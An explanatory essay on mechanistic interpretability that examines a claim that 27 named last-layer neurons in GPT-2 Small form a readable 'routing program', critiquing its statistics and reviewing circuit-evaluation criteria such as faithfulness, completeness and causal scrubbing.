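# Can a Few Named Neurons Account for a Language Model's Routing?

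## What is a neuron in a language model, and what would it mean for neurons to route?

A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar blocks. They acquire their behaviour in training, which adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights. Nobody writes down the rules that the trained weights carry out, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover them from the weights and from the activations, the intermediate numbers that the network produces as it runs.

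Researchers disagree about how small a set of parts can explain what a model does. In *Darkness Visible*, Balogh (2026) interprets 27 individually numbered neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small as a legible "routing program". Judging such a claim requires knowing what a neuron is and what it could mean for neurons to route, since "routing" has several quite different meanings.

### From a token to a prediction

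OpenAI released GPT-2 Small in 2019. It is weak by present standards, but researchers still study it because its weights are public and an ordinary computer can run it. According to *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), the preprint that preceded *Darkness Visible*, the model has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Each layer has 3,072 neurons, and vectors of 768 numbers pass between layers. Layers are numbered from 0, so "layer 11" is the last one.

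To process the final token of the text "The capital of France is", the model looks the token up in a table, gets a vector of 768 numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting state of the residual stream at that position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, which does no processing itself. In the field's shorthand, every layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by input weights and "writes" to the stream by adding its output.

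Each layer has an attention part and an MLP part (MLP stands for multi-layer perceptron). Attention comes first. Its units, called heads, move information between positions, so that a head working at "is" can fetch something from "France". The MLP then works on each position separately and fetches nothing from elsewhere. It takes the stream as attention has left it, after a rescaling step called layer normalisation, as the architecture appendix of *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) sets out for this model. If x is that rescaled vector, the MLP computes

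h = GELU(W_fc · x + b_fc)

MLP(x) = W_proj · h + b_proj

The matrix W_fc turns 768 numbers into 3,072, GELU is applied to each of these separately, and W_proj turns the results back into 768 numbers, which the model adds to the stream. The two b terms are constant offsets. GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The result is close to zero for clearly negative inputs (−3 gives −0.004) and close to the input itself for clearly positive ones (3 gives 2.996). In between, the function changes smoothly, with −1 giving −0.16 and 1 giving 0.84.

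After layer 11 the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix to get one score, called a logit, for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In a vocabulary of three tokens, for example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

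Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a whole text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to the actual next token, and lower is better. Balogh measures 31.79 for the intact GPT-2 Small on a collection of Wikipedia articles, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is based on an average, a large change on a few tokens may barely affect it. For example, halving the probability of the correct token in one case out of a hundred, with the rest unchanged, raises perplexity by only 0.7 per cent.

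### The neuron

A neuron is one of the 3,072 entries of h. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, likewise keep the word for values that come out of an element-wise nonlinearity, and call the coordinates of any other vector "units" or "dimensions". They also rewrite the MLP as a sum over neurons, and this is the most useful way to picture it:

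MLP(x) = h_1 · w_1 + h_2 · w_2 + … + h_3072 · w_3072 + b_proj

Here w_n is column n of W_proj. Each neuron has 768 input weights, which form a row of W_fc, and an offset. Together they determine how strongly a given x activates the neuron. Its output vector, w_n, also has 768 weights and is the same for every token. Only h_n, the amount of w_n that the neuron adds to the stream, varies between tokens.

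One can therefore study a neuron by collecting the tokens on which it is most active, or by multiplying w_n by the unembedding matrix to see which logits it raises and lowers. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that raises the logits of years between 1700 and 2050. It also describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Medium, a larger model with 24 layers, that has large weights even though its output vector barely affects any logit directly. When active, this neuron increases the quantity by which the final normalisation divides the stream, which brings all the logits closer together and makes the model less certain. A list of the tokens the neuron promotes would not show this effect.

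Researchers name neurons by layer and position. Gurnee and colleagues write L23.945 for the neuron just described; Balogh writes N2123 for neuron 2,123 of layer 11. The numbering is arbitrary, since shuffling the rows of W_fc and the columns of W_proj together gives the same model with different neuron numbers. Training also doesn't reliably produce the same neurons twice, so a claim about N2123 is primarily about one particular set of trained weights. Gurnee and colleagues compared neurons over 100 million tokens in models with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. By their threshold, 4.16 per cent of neurons in a GPT-2 Small model and 1.23 per cent in a GPT-2 Medium model had a close counterpart in the other models.

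Three terms recur in tests of such claims. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. Ablation means replacing a component's activation with an uninformative value (zero, its average over a dataset, or a random sample) and measuring what changes. Activation patching means replacing it with the same component's activation from another prompt, such as one about Germany instead of France, and measuring what changes.

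### Three things called routing

In the most literal sense, routing is built into a model's architecture. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains several alternative MLPs, called "experts", and a small trained router that scores them and sends each token to a few. The other experts do not run on that token, and an engineer can log every choice. GPT-2 Small has no such router, so every token goes through all 3,072 neurons in each layer.

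"Routing" can also refer more loosely to gating inside a single MLP layer. For example, suppose a layer takes a pair of numbers (x1, x2) as input and has two neurons with no offsets. To keep the example simple, the neurons use ReLU instead of GELU. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neuron A computes ReLU(x1 − x2) and writes the result times the vector (2, 0). Neuron B computes ReLU(x1 + x2) and writes the result times (0, 1).

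| Input | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output | Rule in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | (4, 4) | (2x1 − 2x2, x1 + x2) |
| (1, −3) | 4 | 0 | (8, 0) | (2x1 − 2x2, 0) |
| (1, 3) | 0 | 4 | (0, 4) | (0, x1 + x2) |
| (−3, 1) | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Within each row, the layer is a linear map, so a small change in the input changes the output in proportion. Which linear map applies depends on which neurons are active. The same holds for a layer of any width. With ReLU, the MLP computes W_proj · D(x) · (W_fc · x + b_fc) + b_proj, where D(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active neuron and a 0 for every inactive one. With GELU, the diagonal entries are Φ(z), which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Balogh claims only that the important GELU neurons behave nearly like binary gates on most tokens of real text.

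In this sense, however, every neuron in every MLP routes, because every neuron gates its own contribution. This follows from the shape of the activation function and is not specific to GPT-2, as Balogh also grants. The claim is interesting only if the on-off states of a few identifiable neurons can stand in for the state of the whole layer. Even then, a neuron such as N2123 cannot switch on its neighbours, because all the neurons in a layer compute at the same time from the same x and none receives another's output. If certain neurons are active together, or never together, that is because of the directions of their input weights, and an "if" statement about one of them summarises a correlation. Balogh describes the routing program as "diagnostic, not causal".

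In a third sense, routing means that a component starts or stops a process later in the network. This sense is causal by definition, and Gurnee and colleagues found a clear example in GPT-2 Medium. Attention heads often put most of their attention on the first token of the text. The vector a head copies from that token is usually very small (for the median head, about 19 times smaller than the average for other tokens). Because a head's attention weights must sum to one, attending more to the first token also leaves less attention for other tokens, so a head that attends mostly to the first token is in effect switched off. Neuron 3,594 of layer 4 writes a vector that pushes one head in layer 5 towards this state. When the researchers deleted the neuron's contribution from that head's input alone, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew.

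Triggering of this kind requires later components that respond to the neuron's output. A neuron in layer 4 of a 24-layer model has many attention heads and MLPs after it, but a neuron in layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, the last layer, has only the final normalisation and the unembedding. Any routing by last-layer neurons must therefore be gating, apart from what they can do through the normalisation step.

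### Why look at neurons at all

A vector of 3,072 numbers can be described in any number of coordinate systems, and it is fair to ask why the one that happens to be in the computer's memory should mean anything. For the residual stream there is no good reason in the architecture. One could rotate the stream, apply the opposite rotation to every matrix that reads from it and the matching one to every matrix that writes to it, and get a model with identical behaviour and entirely different coordinates. (Strictly, layer normalisation spoils this a little.)

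The hidden layer of an MLP is different because GELU acts on each coordinate separately. ReLU does too, and its arithmetic is simpler. Applied to (1, −1), it gives (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The rotation no longer cancels, so the original axes are special to the computation. A coordinate system that the architecture singles out like this is called a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) argues that it only makes sense to ask whether a neuron is interpretable where there is a privileged basis, but that having one doesn't guarantee the neuron is interpretable.

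Training, as well as architecture, can make some axes special. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined why a few coordinates of the residual stream take extreme values, although in theory no coordinate should differ from the others. They ruled out layer normalisation and rounding error as causes and provisionally attributed the extreme values to Adam, the usual training algorithm, which scales its updates coordinate by coordinate. An axis that stands out statistically therefore need not carry a concept that a person would recognise.

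The main reason for doubt about neurons is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, where a feature is some property of the input that the network tracks. In the simplest case, one number stores two features as h = f1 − f2, where each feature is either 0 or 1. ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) the second, unless both are present, in which case they cancel and both are lost. If each feature is present in one input in a hundred, independently of the other, this happens in only one input in ten thousand. *Toy Models of Superposition* reports a corresponding pattern in small networks trained to represent five features in two dimensions. The network kept only the two most important features when features were usually present, but when they were rare it stored extra ones at angles to each other, which caused some interference.

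If real models do this, a single neuron will help represent several unrelated features, which is called polysemanticity, and a one-line description of the neuron will often be wrong. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a LessWrong post, Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013, before this explanation was proposed, that neurons in vision models seemed no easier to interpret than random combinations of neurons. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. If two features are spread diagonally over two neurons, both neurons are polysemantic even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

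For some years this argument led most of the field to use sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think the field gave up on neurons too soon. They point out that earlier comparisons represented neurons by the MLP's output, after W_proj, where no privileged basis exists. When they used the activations before that projection in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the circuits for matching verbs to their subjects were about 100 times smaller. With a better method for choosing the neurons, around 200 were enough for near-perfect scores, on a par with autoencoder features. That is good evidence that interventions can work with few neurons. It does not yet show that each of the 200 has a single meaning, and subject-verb agreement in template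 sentences is one narrow contrast, much less to account for than what a whole layer does on ordinary text.

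## What is the claim about 27 neurons in GPT-2 Small?

To describe how the MLP of layer 11 processes ordinary text, Balogh gives a name and a role to 27 of its 3,072 neurons and leaves the rest unnamed. Seven of the 27 are "consensus" neurons, which are active on most tokens. The other 20, including N2123, are "exception" neurons, which Balogh associates with the minority of tokens where the consensus neurons tend to be silent. According to Balogh, a person can read the activity of the 27 as a short program that records what sort of processing a token gets, but the knowledge that the layer handles remains entangled in the other neurons. A March 2026 preprint identified the consensus neurons and N2123, and the April preprint added the other 19 exception neurons.

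### What a linear map leaves over

The search began with a linear approximation. A linear map with an offset, from the MLP's input to its output, has the form Ax + b, where A is a 768-by-768 matrix and b a vector of 768 numbers. Least-squares regression finds the A and b with the smallest total squared error over a large sample of tokens. What the map misses on a given token is

δ(x) = MLP(x) − (Ax + b)

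and the length of this vector measures how nonlinear the layer's work on that token is. The March preprint computes it for half a million tokens of Wikipedia text. The average length lies between 8 and 12 in layers 0 to 3 and climbs to 44.1 in layer 11, the highest figure in the model.

Balogh first tried to describe the leftover δ with polynomials. Although δ is smooth, because GELU is, polynomials of degree 2 to 7 never explained more than 6 per cent of its variation on held-out data in the highly nonlinear layers. Balogh therefore turned to on-off patterns, counting a neuron as active when its activation exceeds 0.1. The procedure compares how often each neuron is active on tokens with a small leftover (near-linear) and a large one (highly nonlinear). N2123 was active on 0.4 per cent of the near-linear tokens and 80.7 per cent of the highly nonlinear ones. For N2, the figures were 99.1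 per cent and 26.1 per cent. Six more neurons resemble N2 (N2361, N2460, N2928, N1831, N1245 and N2600), and these seven form the consensus.

Part of this contrast follows from how least squares works. Suppose a ReLU neuron's input z, before the nonlinearity, is normally distributed with mean 1.2 and standard deviation 1. The neuron is then active on 88 per cent of tokens. The best straight line through its output is about 0.19 + 0.88z, which misses by only 0.04 at z = 2 but by 0.69 at z = −1. The line fits the neuron in its usual state, so the error is large when the neuron is silent. The reverse holds for a neuron that is rarely active. Where the leftover is large, we should therefore expect mostly-active neurons to be silent and mostly-silent neurons to be active. This does not explain why many neurons should leave their usual state on the same tokens, which is the more interesting part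 of the finding.

### The consensus count

For each token, Balogh counts how many of the seven consensus neurons are active and treats the count as a vote. The March preprint reports the following figures for layer 11. The output norm is the length of the vector the MLP adds to the residual stream.

| Consensus neurons active | Share of tokens | N2123 active | Mean output norm |
|---|---|---|---|
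| 0 of 7 | 2.3% | 94.7% | 194.1 |
| 1 of 7 | 3.8% | 83.6% | 155.5 |
| 2 of 7 | 3.8% | 56.5% | 126.1 |
| 3 of 7 | 5.2% | 24.4% | 102.4 |
| 4 of 7 | 10.6% | 10.3% | 88.6 |
| 5 of 7 | 19.1% | 4.5% | 82.3 |
| 6 of 7 | 29.2% | 1.4% | 76.2 |
| 7 of 7 | 25.9% | 0.5% | 70.0 |

Both columns on the right fall at every step. When all seven neurons are inactive, N2123 is nearly always active and the MLP changes the stream almost three times as much as when all seven are active.

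The seven neurons also tend to be active on the same tokens. In these data, an average consensus neuron is active on about 75 per cent of tokens. If the seven were independent, all of them would be silent on at most about 35 tokens in half a million. The actual number is 11,358, so the neurons respond to many of the same things.

In the April preprint, Balogh requires a consensus neuron to be active on more than three quarters of tokens, to show a more than tenfold difference between the classes of token it favours and avoids, and to write in roughly the direction of the layer's average output at high counts. A new search with these criteria, on 512,000 tokens from the same Wikipedia corpus, returned the same seven neurons. Balogh also gives each of them a linguistic label. N2 is labelled "clausal continuation" because it is active on words like "and" or "but" in the middle of a clause and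 inactive at clause boundaries. N2600 is labelled "concrete reference" because it is active on currency signs, dates and names and hardly ever on abstract adjectives such as "social".

On this reading, the number of active consensus neurons tracks how settled the prediction is before the MLP acts. When the stream enters the MLP, the model's most likely next token has an average probability of 0.249 if all seven are active and 0.057 if none are. Balogh describes the zero-count tokens as paragraph breaks and rare word fragments in 27 per cent of cases, and the tokens at full count as mostly punctuation and function words (the March preprint had put function words at the zero end). On average, the MLP raises the probability of the correct next token when four or fewer consensus neurons are active and slightly lowers it when five or more are.

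### How much of this would chance produce?

Any large layer contains some neurons that are often active together and others that rarely are, so a search through 3,072 neurons will turn up striking cases. The March preprint therefore draws 1,000 random groups of neurons and computes for each the same drop in activity that N2123 shows between the lowest and highest count. The best random group shows a drop of 53.5 percentage points, against 94.3 for the named neurons. The comparison slightly favours the named neurons, because Balogh selected them for their opposite behaviour on tokens with a large leftover. A stricter control would repeat the whole search on data with the dependence between neurons scrambled. Still, the 40-point margin is wide, and the gradient is the best evidence in either preprint that these eight neurons belong together.

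The March preprint also calls N2123 and the consensus neurons "93–98% mutually exclusive", which is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The measure is one minus the share of co-activity:

exclusivity = 1 − P(both active) / P(at least one active)

For N2 and N2123 the preprint finds 95.7 per cent. To see what this is worth, suppose the two neurons had nothing to do with each other. N2 is active on about 88.4 per cent of tokens and N2123 on about 11.3 per cent. Independence would then give

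P(both active) = 0.884 × 0.113 ≈ 0.100

P(at least one active) = 0.884 + 0.113 − 0.100 ≈ 0.897

exclusivity = 1 − 0.100 / 0.897 ≈ 0.89

Two unrelated neurons with these rates would thus score 89 per cent. N2123 is active so rarely that the score would be high however the two neurons were related. Even if N2 were active every time N2123 is, which is the opposite of exclusion, the score would be 1 − 0.113/0.884, or 87 per cent. The observed 95.7 per cent does reflect a real dependence, because it implies that N2 is active on roughly 36 per cent of the tokens where N2123 is active, compared with 88 per cent of all tokens. But that is still too much overlap for the two neurons to form a clean switch.

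The named neurons' average exclusivity is also unexceptional, since 220 of the 1,000 random groups had a higher one. This is unsurprising, because two independent neurons that are each active on 5 per cent of tokens already score 97 per cent. The case for the claim therefore has to rest on the gradient.

### Twenty exception neurons and their program

In the April preprint, Balogh goes on to interpret the neurons behind this pattern. Balogh sorts 20 neurons into three tiers by how often they are active on tokens where N2123 is strongly active. These tokens make up 11.3 per cent of the text, the same share as in the March data, although Balogh raised the threshold for N2123 from 0.1 to 1.0.

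| Tier | Neurons | Active on exception tokens | Claimed function | Share of output norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core (5) | N2123, N2910, N740, N1611, N2044 | 90–100% | Reset the prediction towards common function words | 54% |
| Differentiators (10) | N2462, N2173, N1602, N1800, N2379, N1715, N611, N3066, N584, N2378 | 35–88% | Suppress wrong candidates, repair word fragments | 23% |
| Specialists (5) | N2921, N2709, N971, N2679, N737 | 14–37% | Detect paragraph and clause boundaries | 4% |

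The output vectors of the Core neurons all raise the same few tokens: "the", "in", "and", "a" and the comma. Balogh interprets this as a generic guess that the model starts from when it has little information about a token, and that the remaining neurons then adjust to the context. The Differentiators make the guess more specific, mainly by lowering the scores of wrong continuations. Two of them, N584 and N2378, are usually active together. The Specialists are a looser group. One of them, N737, is active at paragraph breaks and seldom at the same time as any other. Removing the Core raises perplexity less than removing the Differentiators does, so a large share of the norm doesn't imply a large effect on the model's predictions.

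Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already studied four of these neurons (N2123, N2910, N584 and N2378) in GPT-2 Small as "entropy neurons", which adjust the model's confidence through the final normalisation. Neither preprint cites their paper, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

Balogh calls the Core a "fused mega-neuron" because its members are nearly always active together. The evidence is their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens on which both neurons are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The exclusivity measure is one minus this fraction. Pairs in the Core score between 0.91 and 0.998. High base rates inflate Jaccard similarity just as low ones inflate exclusivity. Balogh notes that two independent neurons would reach 0.90 if each were active on 95 per cent of the tokens, and argues that 0.998 is far beyond that. But two independent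 neurons that were each active on 99.9 per cent of exception tokens would also score 0.998. And since N2123 is active on all exception tokens by definition, its similarity to another neuron on those tokens is just the other neuron's rate. The Core neurons are certainly almost always active on these tokens, but the Jaccard figures cannot establish whether they are connected in any further way.

Balogh summarizes this in pseudocode. Roughly, it counts the active consensus neurons and checks whether N2123 is active. If N2123 is active, the Core resets the prediction towards function words, the Differentiators suppress wrong candidates and repair fragments, and the Specialists mark boundaries. Otherwise, the token takes the ordinary path. On that path, when at least five consensus neurons are active, the MLP's contribution is slightly harmful on average, but the architecture can't skip it. On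 both paths, the roughly 3,040 remaining neurons strengthen or weaken signals that attention has already placed in the stream. This work is distributed across them, and Balogh doesn't claim to be able to interpret it neuron by neuron.

The "if" in this program tests only N2123. The consensus count appears at the top and in a comment, but no instruction depends on it. The two branches also have similar effects, since the output vector of N2123 has a cosine similarity of 0.838 with the average output vector of the consensus neurons (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). Balogh therefore writes that both paths push towards the same safe vocabulary and differ in when they are active.

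The layer also supports at least one other program, which Balogh described earlier, in the March preprint. It is built on eight neurons, of which only N2600 is among the later 27. Its central neuron is N2821, and its main rule applies a correction for function words when N2821 is active and the other seven are silent. Balogh obtained it from a different comparison, between barely nonlinear tokens and those that a linear map handles by default. He also used these eight neurons to test whether on-off states are enough to tell which tokens need nonlinear processing. A logistic regression predicted whether a token belonged to the most nonlinear quarter. It was right 79.2 per cent of the time with on-off states and 78.8 per cent with the exact activations, so reducing the activations to on and off did not reduce accuracy. Both figures are only slightly above the 75 per cent that always answering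 "no" would achieve. The exact activations were better for predicting the size of the MLP's output, explaining 36 per cent of the variation, against 22 per cent for on-off states.

### "In 1969, astronauts landed on the"

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons, so one can add it to the stream one group of neurons at a time and convert the stream into a prediction after each group. Balogh built a version of GPT-2 Small that does this tier by tier without changing any weights. The tiers' outputs add up to the layer's original output to within 0.00006 in every coordinate. Any other division of the 3,072 neurons into groups would match equally well, so the match confirms that the split output adds up correctly but is not evidence for these particular tiers.

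For the text "In 1969, astronauts landed on the", attention has already brought in the relevant information, so the stream favours "moon" before the MLP contributes anything. Adding the Core's output shifts the prediction towards "the", a bad continuation of a text that already ends in "the", which illustrates how little the Core's push depends on the context. Adding the Differentiators lowers the probability of wrong candidates. The remaining neurons then shift the prediction back to "moon", with the probability spread differently over the alternatives. Balogh found this sequence of changes in ten of the 12 prompts tested. In the other two, the next token was the first fragment of a longer word.

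The analyst chooses the order of the steps. In the model, all the neurons contribute at once, and adding the tiers in another order would change the intermediate predictions but not the final one. The prediction in the example begins and ends as "moon". The named neurons push the prediction away from the right answer and weaken some competing predictions, and the unnamed ones restore the right answer, so the readable part of the program doesn't produce the answer for this sentence. The example agrees with Balogh's view that the layer adjusts knowledge received from earlier layers, a view the April preprint extends to the "knowledge neurons" of earlier research.

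### Untrained weights, other layers and other thresholds

The architecture alone could in principle produce a pattern like the consensus gradient, without any learning. To test this, Balogh ran the analysis on a GPT-2 with random weights. There the exception neuron's activity varies by less than 2 percentage points with the consensus count, compared with 94.3 in the trained model, and the highest Jaccard similarity in the Core is 0.53. The trained model's numbers therefore don't arise automatically from the architecture. But neuron 2123 in the untrained network is an arbitrary neuron, unrelated to the trained neuron with the same number, and Balogh reports no new search for the most suitable neurons there. The control therefore leaves open how good a "program" a thorough search could find in random weights.

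In the April preprint, Balogh also looks for the same structure in the other 11 layers. No pair of neurons there has a Jaccard similarity above 0.384, so Balogh concludes that readable routing appears only in the last layer, the model's final opportunity to adjust a prediction. But Balogh used an automatic search for this survey, and the same search found nothing above 0.123 in layer 11. The 0.998 comes from neurons Balogh had already identified. Because the search missed the Core in layer 11, where it is known to exist, it cannot show that the other layers lack one. The March preprint had reported smaller sets of consensus neurons in other layers, with one neuron each in layers 0 and 7 and three each in layers 8 and 10.

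Results like these also depend on the threshold for counting a neuron as active. Balogh varied the general threshold from 0.01 to 1.0 and reports that the structure persists throughout. At every setting, the Jaccard similarity in the Core is at least 0.45 and the exception neuron's activity has a spread of at least 11 percentage points. The direction of the effect is therefore robust, but its size may not be, and the headline figures, a similarity of 0.998 and a spread of 94.3 points, come from favourable settings.

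### A readout, and an actual switch

The April preprint compares N2123 to a display that shows the result of a vote, since removing the display doesn't change the result. This is consistent with the disclaimer that the program is "diagnostic, not causal". Setting N2123 to zero changes perplexity by less than 0.1 per cent, and the March preprint found no effect from forcing it on. Balogh lists among the limitations that the work covers only one model and one kind of text, and the March preprint reports that the pattern did not carry over cleanly to larger versions of GPT-2.

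An earlier preprint, Balogh's *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026), uses "routing" in a more literal sense. For a given layer of a trained model, Balogh fits a linear map to the MLP as described above, then trains a small gate that uses the MLP's input to select either the full MLP or the linear substitute for each token. In its simplest form, the gate is a logistic regression with one weight per input dimension and an offset. In GPT-2 models, such gates sent between 25 and 56 per cent of a layer's computations to the substitute while raising perplexity by less than 1 per cent. In a few layers, perplexity fell slightly.

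The gates achieved this even though, given one token that needed the MLP and one that didn't, they ranked the pair correctly only 54 to 61 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. These errors did little harm because the linear map barely increases the loss (the negative log-probability of the correct token) on most tokens. In layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, the median increase was 0.003, while for the worst 5 per cent of tokens it exceeded 0.45. Since only a few tokens badly need the nonlinearity, it makes sense to ask what distinguishes them, which is the background to the search for consensus and exception neurons.

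The result does not directly apply to layer 11 of GPT-2 Small. Balogh tested GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and four Pythia models. In GPT-2 Medium, the last layer was a poor candidate for replacement, because using the linear map for every token there raised perplexity by 12.3 per cent, compared with 1.6 per cent in the least affected layer. Replacement generally hurt Pythia models more than GPT-2 models.

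The same preprint gives a reason to be cautious about naming. At first the gates seemed to separate function words from content words, with correlations of up to 0.62 in GPT-2 Medium. Balogh then listed 221 tokens that appeared to need the full MLP in one sample of Wikipedia text and measured them again in other text. The new scores had a correlation with the old ones of 0.04 on other Wikipedia articles and −0.06 on fiction. Whether a token needed the nonlinearity depended on its context and hardly at all on which token it was. Balogh concluded that researchers should routinely check such interpretations on a second corpus. The April preprint assigns roles to the 27 neurons largely from the tokens they favour, and it bases those roles on Wikipedia text alone.

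## When is a mechanistic account complete?

Most of the evidence for the 27 neurons consists of correlations between their activity, the layer's output and the tokens in the text. Correlation is the weakest of five standards for a mechanistic account. The second is predicting when a behaviour will occur, on inputs that nobody used to build the account. The third and fourth require interventions. Removing the named parts should destroy the behaviour (the removal test), and the named parts should sustain it when a researcher ablates everything else (the sufficiency test). The fifth and most demanding standard is that a person writes a replacement for the parts that reproduces the model's output. This order is approximate, because a set of parts can pass the removal test and fail the sufficiency test, or the reverse.

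*Interpretability in the Wild* introduced the criteria that researchers now use for the middle of this scale. It examines how GPT-2 Small performs indirect object identification. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The proposed circuit contains 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" appears twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and some copy the remaining name.

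If this account is right, repeating both names should make the model more likely to get the answer wrong. When the researchers added a sentence that mentions Mary again, the share of cases in which GPT-2 Small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated John instead, the share was 0.4 per cent. This supports the idea that the model detects duplicate names, but many different sets of heads could do that. The researchers also concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

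### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the whole model and C a circuit inside it. F(C) is the average task score when a researcher ablates everything outside C that the study covers. The score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", and ablation means replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three different names. The choice of replacement value can change the result. The intact model's score, F(M), is 3.56. The circuit alone comes within 0.46 of that, preserving 87 per cent of the logit difference.

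Arora and colleagues use versions of the criteria that also subtract F(∅), the score that remains when every component under study is ablated:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

completeness score = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

M∖C is the model with the circuit ablated and the rest intact. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness score of 0.

Suppose the intact model scores 4.5 and the fully ablated one 0.5. The circuit alone scores 4.1, and the model without the circuit scores 2.9. Then

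faithfulness = (4.1 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9

completeness score = (2.9 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.6

The circuit alone produces 0.9 of the behaviour, and the model without the circuit produces 0.6. If the circuit and the rest of the model made separate contributions that simply added up, removing the circuit would leave 0.1, and the two scores would sum to 1. They sum to 1.5, so the model can produce much of the behaviour in more than one way. A second mechanism may work in parallel with the circuit, or other components may take over only after the circuit is removed. Both explanations fit these scores. A researcher who reported only the 0.9 would have shown that the circuit can produce most of the behaviour, but not that more than half of the behaviour remains when the circuit is deleted.

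A sum well below 1 suggests the opposite, that the circuit and the rest of the model work only in combination. A completeness score of 0 therefore doesn't show by itself that the circuit explains the behaviour. Deleting the table of token vectors also destroys every behaviour of the model, but nobody would say that the table explains them.

The original completeness criterion in *Interpretability in the Wild* is stricter than this single score. For every subset K of the circuit, the quantity

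|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should respond alike to the same damage. If K is the entire circuit, the formula gives |F(∅) − F(M∖C)|, which is the completeness score before rescaling. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so the researchers sampled them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. A search that deliberately looked for bad cases found subsets with differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score. By its own strictest test, the circuit is therefore incomplete.

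The same study shows that faithfulness can be misleading. A cruder circuit, which left out the backup heads and the heads that oppose the right answer, came within 0.1 of the full model's score, closer than the 26-head circuit. Its weakness appeared only when the researchers knocked out the same parts of both the crude circuit and the full model, and the full model performed much better.

The whole model is also a perfect circuit by both normalised measures, which is why a third criterion is necessary. Minimality requires every component v to matter. Removing v on its own is too crude a check, because a twin with the same function may hide the effect. For each v, the researchers therefore look for a set K of other components in the circuit such that

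|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

is large. With the twin in K, the contribution of v becomes visible. Every component of the 26-head circuit passed, though some accounted for only about 1 per cent of the original score. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which applies statistical tests to several published circuits, found two from which one could remove 20 per cent of the connections with little effect.

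Researchers test faithfulness far more often than completeness. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of a model's performance on a task. They note that there is no definitive way to verify completeness, and that few researchers use the test over many subsets because it is complicated and takes a lot of computation.

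### Testing the interpretation as well as the parts

All three criteria evaluate a set of components, regardless of how the components are labeled. Swapping the labels "detects duplicates" and "copies names" would not have changed any of the scores. Testing the labels requires using them to predict the effect of an intervention.

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, proposes a general procedure for testing whether a mechanistic account is complete. A hypothesis consists of a diagram of the model's computation, a simpler diagram that a person can understand, and a correspondence between the two. For example, a hypothesis about a network that takes three numbers might be that component A represents whether the first number exceeds 3, component B whether the second does, and component D whether at least one of them does, and that the third number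 and component C are irrelevant.

If this is right, the activation of A on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since the first number exceeds 3 in both. The same is true of D, but not of B, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 doesn't. C can take its activation from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all the permitted swaps at once, choosing the donor inputs at random and working back from the output. It measures success by how much of the model's performance remains.

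Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Two partial versions of the hypothesis preserved 88 and 84 per cent of the model's performance, and the most specific version preserved 72 per cent. A more detailed account permits more swaps, so it can fail in more ways. A second test examined induction, in which a model continues a repeated sequence by predicting "B" after "A B … A". The usual simple description of how attention heads do this preserved only 35 per cent of a two-layer model's performance. The figure rose to 86 per cent after the researchers added several more routes for information to the description.

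A good score doesn't guarantee a correct account. If two properties always occur together in the data, the test cannot show which of them a component represents. An account that overlooks components opposing the behaviour can also score too well. The scale is hard to interpret too. In the discussion below the post, one of the method's developers wrote that he no longer really knew what the percentages meant, and he doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy.

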